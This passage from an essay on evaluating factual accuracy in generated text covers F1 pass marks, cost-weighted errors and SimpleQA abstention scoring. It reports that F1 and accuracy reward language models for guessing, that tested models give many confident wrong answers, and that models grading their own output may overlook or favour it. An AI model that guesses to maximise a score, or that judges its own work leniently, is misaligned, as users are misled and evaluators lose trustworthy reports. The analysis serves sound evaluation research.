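| 0.90 | 18% | 7 of 40 facts | 8 of 48 claims |

A note can therefore pass at 0.70 with 34 inventions if it also contains all 40 facts. The mark allows more inventions than omissions because each invention makes the text longer, while the reference list stays the same length. A text with both kinds of error can have fewer of each. If precision and recall are equal, a mark of 0.70 allows 30% of the claims to be unsupported and 30% of the facts to be missing.

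Of the three summaries in the first section, A contains no false claim but fails with an F1 of 0.57, while C passes with 0.82 even though three of its 12 claims are unsupported. A omits so much that rejecting it may be right, but a reader who can look up missing facts and can't easily spot invented ones would be safer with A.

Raising the pass mark does not make F1 reflect how serious an error is. A note that omits one of the 40 facts and has no other errors has an F1 of 0.99, even if the missing fact is a penicillin allergy.

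### From fixed fields to free text

A form for extracting data has a fixed list of fields, such as the patient's age, sex and diagnosis, so everyone who scores a system against it knows what it should contain. Even then, the scoring rules can decide whether a system passes. *Automated extraction of Biomarker information from pathology reports* gives an F1 of 0.556 for extracting diagnoses when the extracted words must match the reference exactly, and 0.773 when an overlap is enough. With a pass mark of 0.70, the system would pass only under the overlap rule. In *Precision information extraction for rare disease epidemiology at scale*, F1 rose from 0.755 to 0.836 when the test data left out two of the eight kinds of item, abbreviations and diseases.

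Language models have made these comparisons harder. *Exploring the use of a Large Language Model for data extraction* (2024) explains that older systems usually had to find every mention of an item in a text, whereas a language model gives a single answer. The model was right 80% of the time on a collection where older systems had F1 scores of 76% to 78%, but the researchers warn that the different evaluation methods limit the comparison.

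Free text has no fixed fields, so the evaluator has to list the items the output should contain, and the length and detail of that list affect recall. In the scoring method of Cao and colleagues, the list is made up of the correct items in the output and the items that the judge, after reading it, reports as missing. Suppose a system extracts ten items, of which eight are correct. If the judge names four missing items, recall is 8/12 and F1 is 0.73. If the judge names five, recall is 8/13 and F1 falls just below 0.70, so one more reported omission makes the system fail.

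A pass mark of 0.70 would give different results across the studies of generated text in earlier sections. None of the six models that Jafari and colleagues tested would pass on any of their three sets of questions, because the highest F1 was 0.37. In the table from Santillana's Formula 1 study, two of five models would pass in English and none in Portuguese. Some of this variation reflects real differences in quality, but much of it probably comes from how the evaluators made the lists and found the evidence.

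### How chance blurs a pass

An evaluation covers a sample of texts, and another sample would give a slightly different score. Suppose a system has a mean F1 of 0.72 on 100 summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.20 across summaries. The standard error of the mean is 0.20 ÷ √100, or 0.02, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.68 to 0.76. The system's true average could easily be below 0.70. With only 25 summaries, the interval would run from about 0.64 to 0.80. The evaluator would need about 385 summaries with the same mean to raise the lower end to 0.70.

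Published intervals can be much wider. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* reports an F1 of 0.609 for a model that predicts a side effect of chemotherapy. The 95% interval runs from 0.496 to 0.706, so the true F1 could be about 0.50 or could just reach 0.70. *AI-assisted literature mining of perovskite ink formulations* estimates an F1 of about 69% for data that a language model extracted from papers on solar-cell materials. Only 20 records had been validated by hand, which is too few to distinguish 69% from 70%.

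Repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. If a system's true average is 0.68 and the standard error is 0.02, it has about a 16% chance of scoring 0.70 or higher. A developer who tests five such versions, each on a new sample, has a 58% chance that at least one will pass. Requiring the lower end of the confidence interval to reach the mark makes lucky passes much rarer, but good systems will then fail if the sample is too small. Canales (2021) offers a method and free software, SLiCE, for planning evaluations of clinical language software, including the sample size.

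A larger sample does not correct a judge's bias. If the judge misses most omissions, testing 1,000 summaries instead of 100 only gives a more precise estimate of an inflated score.

### The case for a conventional mark

A conventional mark is still useful if the evaluator fixes it before testing, because people then can't lower it after a disappointing result or choose one that their own system happens to meet. Hindiyeh and colleagues set their 70% mark for matching ratings before the study, so their 82.2% is more convincing than if they had chosen the mark afterwards. A shared mark also lets buyers apply the same requirement to several products and helps developers notice when a new version is worse than the last.

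None of these benefits depends on 0.70 being the right number. A mark of 0.65 or 0.75 would work equally well for comparison, as long as the texts, the reference lists and the judge stay the same. If the reference lists or the judge change, the same text can pass in one evaluation and fail in another. With a pass mark of 0.70 for precision, GPT-4's biographies would have passed under one of the original versions of FActScore and failed when Lage and Ostermann rescored them with open models.

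## Setting the trade-off from the cost of each error

An F1 pass mark determines how many unsupported claims an evaluator will accept in return for fewer omissions, often without anyone having chosen that trade-off. To choose it deliberately, the evaluator can give each kind of error a cost and add up the costs for each text:

Total cost = (unsupported claims × cost of each) + (omitted facts × cost of each)

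The table applies three sets of costs to the summaries from the first section.

| Summary | Unsupported | Omitted | Both errors cost 1 | Unsupported costs 5, omitted costs 1 | Unsupported costs 1, omitted costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 30 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 8 |

If an invention and an omission are equally bad, B and C tie. A is best if an invention is five times as bad, and C is best if an omission is five times as bad.

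These costs are judgements that depend on who will use the text and for what. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. Two doctors could also disagree about how serious the errors in the same summary are.

The doctors may not need to agree on an exact figure. If an invention costs *r* times as much as an omission, A costs 6, B costs 2*r* + 2 and C costs 3*r* + 1. C has the lowest cost when *r* is below 1, B when it is between 1 and 2, and A when it is above 2. Doctors whose estimates of *r* run from 3 to 10 would all choose A. If their estimates ran from 0.5 to 3, they would have to settle the disagreement before choosing.

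Adding up costs also assumes that the tenth omission matters as much as the first. A garbled fact counts as both an invention and an omission, so its cost is the sum of the two unless the evaluator gives it a cost of its own. Totals rise with the length of the source, so they can be used to compare summaries of the same record but not of different records.

### Choosing beta

F-beta does not rank the summaries the same way as these costs. F0.5, the usual choice when inventions matter more, puts A last, narrowly behind C, although A has the lowest cost whenever an invention is more than twice as bad as an omission. F2 puts C first, as does treating an omission as five times as bad as an invention.

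F-beta doesn't track the total cost of errors, even when beta matches the cost ratio. In its count form, an omission has β² times the weight of an invention, so a 5 to 1 cost for inventions suggests β² = 0.2, or a beta of about 0.45. A and B then tie at 0.80, even though B's errors cost twice as much as A's. They tie because the denominator also includes correct facts, and B's eight correct facts offset more error than A's four.

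An evaluator who needs a single F-beta score can use examples to choose beta. The people who will use the texts rank a few of them, and the evaluator then looks for values of beta that give the same ranking. For the three summaries, A comes first when beta is below 0.45, B when it is between 0.45 and 0.77, and C when it is above 0.77. A value chosen this way may not suit texts with very different lengths or error rates, so the evaluator should check it on a second set of texts.

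### What maximising F1 asks of a writer

Costs also tell a writer what to do with a doubtful claim. Suppose that a claim has a chance *q* of correctly supplying a fact on the reference list. Including it avoids an omission if it is right and adds an unsupported claim if it is wrong. It is worth including when

*q* > cost of an unsupported claim ÷ (cost of an unsupported claim + cost of an omission).

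If an invention and an omission are equally bad, a system should include a claim only when it is more than 50% likely to be correct. This threshold rises to 83% if an invention is five times as bad as an omission, and falls to 17% if an omission is five times as bad as an invention.

A writer who wants the highest F1 should instead set the threshold at half the best F1 the system can achieve, a result that *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* derives for detectors. In the count form of F1, one more claim adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, 2*q* to the numerator, so it raises the score when *q* is greater than half the current F1.

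If the best achievable F1 is 0.70, the threshold is 35%. A model summarising a patient's record should then list a drug that the patient has only a 40% chance of taking. Setting this threshold equal to the one based on costs shows what F1 assumes about the two errors:

cost of an unsupported claim ÷ cost of an omission = F1 ÷ (2 − F1)

The right-hand side is F-star. At an F1 of 0.70, F-star is 0.54, so the writer acts as if an omission were nearly twice as bad as an invention. F-star is never above 1, so maximising F1 never treats an invention as worse than an omission. F1 alone is therefore unsuitable for training or selecting a model if you believe inventions are worse.

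The same reasoning gives a threshold of F-beta ÷ (1 + β²) for the weighted score. At a score of 0.70, the threshold is 56% for F0.5 and 14% for F2.

Thresholds based on costs stay the same whoever is writing, but the F1 threshold falls as the writer gets worse. If the best F1 is 0.40, claims with a 20% chance of being right are worth including. The F1 threshold also depends on the other candidate claims. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* gives the example of an item with a 10% chance of being right, which is worth including if it is the most likely item in its batch. In a large batch where every other item has a 50% chance, the best F1 is about 0.67 and the item is well below the 33% threshold.

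A system that can't distinguish right items from wrong ones gets its highest expected F1 by including everything. The paper considers software that tags medical articles with 26,853 subject labels. If the software lost the information it needed to recognise rare labels, maximising the average F1 across labels would make it assign those labels often.

The rule assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that 35% of the claims given a 35% chance of being right are right. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) shows that a score that only ranks the items correctly can also work, with the threshold chosen to maximize F-measure on the training data.

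Generated text fits the rule's other assumptions less well. The rule assumes that each item can be included or left out independently, but a sentence about a treatment may make no sense without the diagnosis. It also assumes a single count of correct items, so the threshold is only approximate when evaluators count supported claims and covered facts separately.

The rule holds for F1 at *K*, the score that *Only Say What You Know* uses for long answers, only until the text has *K* supported claims. After that, another claim raises the score only if it is more likely to be right than the average claim in the text. For a text with 32 supported claims out of 40 and *K* = 32, the threshold rises from about 44% to 80%.

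### When to answer "I don't know"

Short factual questions make the trade-off easier to study, because the model either answers or declines. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions that each have one indisputable answer. A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The share of all questions answered correctly serves as recall, and the share of attempted questions answered correctly serves as precision. Their harmonic mean is

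F-score = 2*c* ÷ (2*c* + 2*i* + *n*),

where *c*, *i* and *n* are the numbers of correct, incorrect and unattempted questions. A wrong answer has twice the weight of a refusal because it lowers precision and also leaves the question without a correct answer.

Wei and colleagues warn that this F-score always rewards guessing when a model is more than 50% sure, a problem Adam Kalai pointed out to them. The exact threshold is lower. If a guess has probability *q* of being correct, it adds 1 to the denominator and an average of 2*q* to the numerator, so guessing raises the expected score whenever *q* is above half the current F-score. For GPT-4o, which scored 38.4%, the threshold is about 19%.

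As an alternative, Wei and colleagues suggest giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and a fixed penalty for a wrong answer. The table shows results for four of the models they tested, with penalties of 1 and 9 points. The first four columns are percentages, and the last two are points per 100 questions.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | F-score | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 9 |
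|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | 9.2 | 44.8 | −5.4 | −390.2 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | 38.4 | −22.6 | −509.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | 35.0 | 35.0 | −7.2 | −296.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 19.6 | 75.3 | 8.2 | −14.5 | −171.3 |

GPT-4o is second by F-score but last with either penalty. With a penalty of 9, Claude 3 Haiku comes first because it seldom answers, and a program that always replied "I don't know" would beat all four models. A high penalty can therefore reward a model that is almost useless, so the evaluator should also check how many questions each model answers.

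The F-score is still in use. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) removed duplicates and faulty labels to produce a set of 1,000 questions, with F1 as the main score. Gemini 2.5 Pro led at the time with 55.6%, which gives a guessing threshold of about 28%. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a language model, uses the same questions and explains that F1 makes declining to answer "neither free nor fatal". That is true, but the penalty for declining depends on the model's own score and not on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

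Siddiqui, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lightweight Reliability*, used the F-score to evaluate a training method meant to reduce hallucination. On SimpleQA, the method raised the F-score of Llama 3.1 8B from 6.76% to 7.35%. Correct answers rose from 6.67% to 7.33%, but wrong answers also rose, from 90.67% to 92.00%. The F-score therefore improved even though the model gave about two more wrong answers for each additional right one. The changes involve only a few answers, so they are weak evidence about the method itself. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that models with equal F-scores can have different rates of error and refusal, and they suggest future measures with costs suited to each use.

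### Announcing the penalty

A model can't adjust its answers to a penalty it doesn't know about. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) therefore proposes adding the scoring rule to each question. The model is told to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. The expected score for answering is

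*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *q* is above *t*. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The 2025 paper gives 2 for the 75% threshold, which does not fit its formula.) This is the earlier cost rule in another form, with the penalty as the cost of an invention relative to an omission.

Most of the popular tests that the paper reviewed give no credit for "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by guessing. The paper argues that adding more hallucination tests won't change this incentive while the popular tests keep rewarding guesses. It proposes instead adding confidence targets to the popular tests, even if the targets are somewhat arbitrary.

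Kalai and colleagues tested a later version of the idea in February 2026 with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. On SimpleQA, they applied a simple method for reducing hallucination, in which the model answers twice, checks whether the answers agree, and declines if they don't. Each cell in the table gives the average score per question without the method, then with it.

| Model | No penalty, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
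|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Without a penalty, the method lowers every model's score, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1, it raises every score whether or not the model is given the rule, so the penalty alone is enough to make the method worthwhile. Stating the rule improves the models' scores even without the method, most of all for Grok 4.

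The models did not adjust enough to higher stakes. Without the method, all four scored below zero at stated penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better to decline every question. Wei and colleagues also found in 2024 that models overstated their confidence, so claims that pass a stated threshold of 90% may be much less certain than that.

The F-score discourages guessing more than accuracy does. Kalai and colleagues report that o4-mini answered 20.6% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly, compared with 16.0% and 20.8% for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini has lower accuracy but a higher F-score, about 23% against 21%. Its lead is much larger if each correct answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses one, with −4.8 points per 100 questions against −56.2 for o4-mini.

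Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people asking ordinary questions rarely state a confidence threshold. Long texts raise another problem because a summary can contain both certain and doubtful claims. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* suggests treating a response with any falsehood as an error, but notes that it would be natural to consider how many falsehoods the response contains. An evaluator could instead apply the threshold to each claim, and would then also need a reference list to count omissions.

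### Separate floors

An evaluator can avoid trading one error for the other by setting separate minimums for precision and recall. If both minimums are 0.80, B passes, A fails on recall and C fails on precision. With a minimum F1 of 0.80 instead, C would also pass.

Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models*, come close to this approach. Their system turns nurses' speech into notes with fields for data, action, response and teaching. They use F1 to measure whether the system fills the right fields, and measure precision separately by splitting each note into claims and checking them against a transcript. They count the notes with precision below 1.00 and below 0.95, but don't set a limit on how many may fall short. On average, 2.51% of the claims were unsupported.

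Neither score measures how many facts a note omits. A field counts as filled even if a dose is missing from it, so this design doesn't guarantee a minimum recall. GPT-4o also checked the claims in notes it had written itself, and may have missed its own mistakes.

Floors are stricter for short texts. A note with 10 claims fails a precision floor of 0.95 if one claim is unsupported, while a note with 20 claims can contain one unsupported claim and still pass. Floors also create sharp cutoffs. If the precision and recall floors are both 0.80, a text with a precision of 0.79 and perfect recall fails, while a text that scores 0.80 on both passes. Floors also don't show which of two passing texts is better.

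### Severity weights

Errors of the same kind can also differ in severity. In the CREOLA study by Asgari and colleagues, doctors found nine times as many omissions as hallucinations, but a greater share of the hallucinations were major. If each major error counts as much as ten minor ones, the weighted total for omissions is only about 4.5 times as large as the total for hallucinations.

The weight of ten is invented, and it implies that ten missing appointment times are as bad as one missing allergy, which few doctors would accept. Fox and colleagues' pipeline avoids this problem by flagging any note that lacks a critical fact, however good the rest is. But the results then depend heavily on which facts are classed as critical, and reviewers may disagree about that.

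### Limits by type of error and by field

Simmons, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline*, set different rules for different types of error. They work mainly at the UK Health Security Agency, where reviewers extract details from published studies. They had Llama 3 70B extract 173 items from 24 studies of measures against COVID-19, and compared the results with what people had extracted earlier.

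Inventions and major misrepresentations always counted as unacceptable. Missing data were unacceptable if a human reviewer could have found them in the article. A minor error was acceptable if a person might reasonably have made it and it was unlikely to mislead. Two reviewers applied these rules independently and then agreed on a verdict. The table shows the fields they assessed in at least 21 studies.

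| Field | Fully accurate | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 79% | 92% |
| Setting | 71% | 92% |
| Study design | 71% | 90% |
| Participants or population | 24% | 67% |
| Time period | 29% | 54% |
| Outcomes | 4% | 50% |
| Measures studied | 17% | 46% |

Overall, 68% of the items were acceptable, so the system would fail for every field under a single pass mark of 70% and pass for every field under one of 65%, even though half the results for outcomes were unusable. If each field had its own pass mark, an agency could let the system extract objectives and settings and have people extract outcomes.

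A ban on invention is not enough, because only two of the 173 items in these results were inventions, while 37 were major errors of other kinds and eight were missing.

Setting a separate limit for each field takes a lot of data. For objectives, 22 of 24 items were acceptable, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 74% to 98%. Three of the 24 studies had also helped the team develop its prompts, so the results may be slightly too favourable. The rules depend on judgement, because reviewers had to decide which mistakes a person might reasonably make. The rules are also based on the assumption that a human would act as second reviewer, so the same limits could be too loose for a system working alone.

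### Stating a preference for one error

Some developers simply decide which error matters more. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Automated literature research and review-generation method based on large language models*, built a system that writes reviews of chemistry research. They focused on preventing false statements and were fairly tolerant of missing information. The system asks the model each question about an article five times and combines the answers, on the assumption that invented details will rarely recur.

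A doctoral student checked 875 results from this step. Precision was 100%, recall was 57.47% and F1 was 72.99%. The published rates imply that the system extracted 50 relevant answers correctly, missed or only partly extracted 37, and invented none, which fits the developers' stated preference. The system would pass an F1 threshold of 0.70 even though it missed or only partly extracted more than two fifths of the relevant answers.

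Wu and colleagues' safety claim is weaker than it looks. They are 95% confident that the risk of hallucination in this step is below 0.5%, but that figure is a share of the 788 cases in which the article had nothing relevant to extract. The system gave only 50 answers in the sample, and by the same statistical method, finding no errors in 50 answers is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7%.

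Preferring one kind of error to the other also doesn't limit how much of it the developer will accept. A system that extracted one correct answer and missed the other 86 would have perfect precision too. Wu and colleagues report recall, but a buyer would still have to decide how much missing information is too much.

### Comparing with human writers

Another option is to require a model to do at least as well as people on the same task. Wu and colleagues divided 14 published reviews into 89 passages and had models write about the same topics using the literature the originals cited. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's passages scored 23.63% higher than the human ones on average, and Qwen2-72B's reached 64.81% of the human score.

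Language models did all the scoring, and in part of the evaluation each model scored its own writing. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that models can favour their own text and longer answers. Their 27 criteria also produce a general quality score, which does not show whether the human or the machine invented or omitted more content.

In a narrower comparison, Su and colleagues had GPT-4o write notes from either a human transcript of a nurse's speech or one from their speech recogniser. They decided in advance that the recogniser could lower F1 by no more than 0.05. They report that average F1 met this limit, falling from 0.85 to 0.82, but F1 for the "action" field fell from 0.83 to 0.77, which is more than the limit allowed for the average. Because GPT-4o wrote the notes in both cases, the test measures only the effect of the speech recogniser and doesn't show whether the notes are as good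 as those written by nurses.

A human standard can be too low as well as hard to measure. A model could match the clinicians' notes that Fox and colleagues audited and still make serious errors. People and models may also make different errors. In one of the CREOLA experiments, clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than GPT-4's but fewer omissions, so choosing between them still required setting a cost for each type of error.
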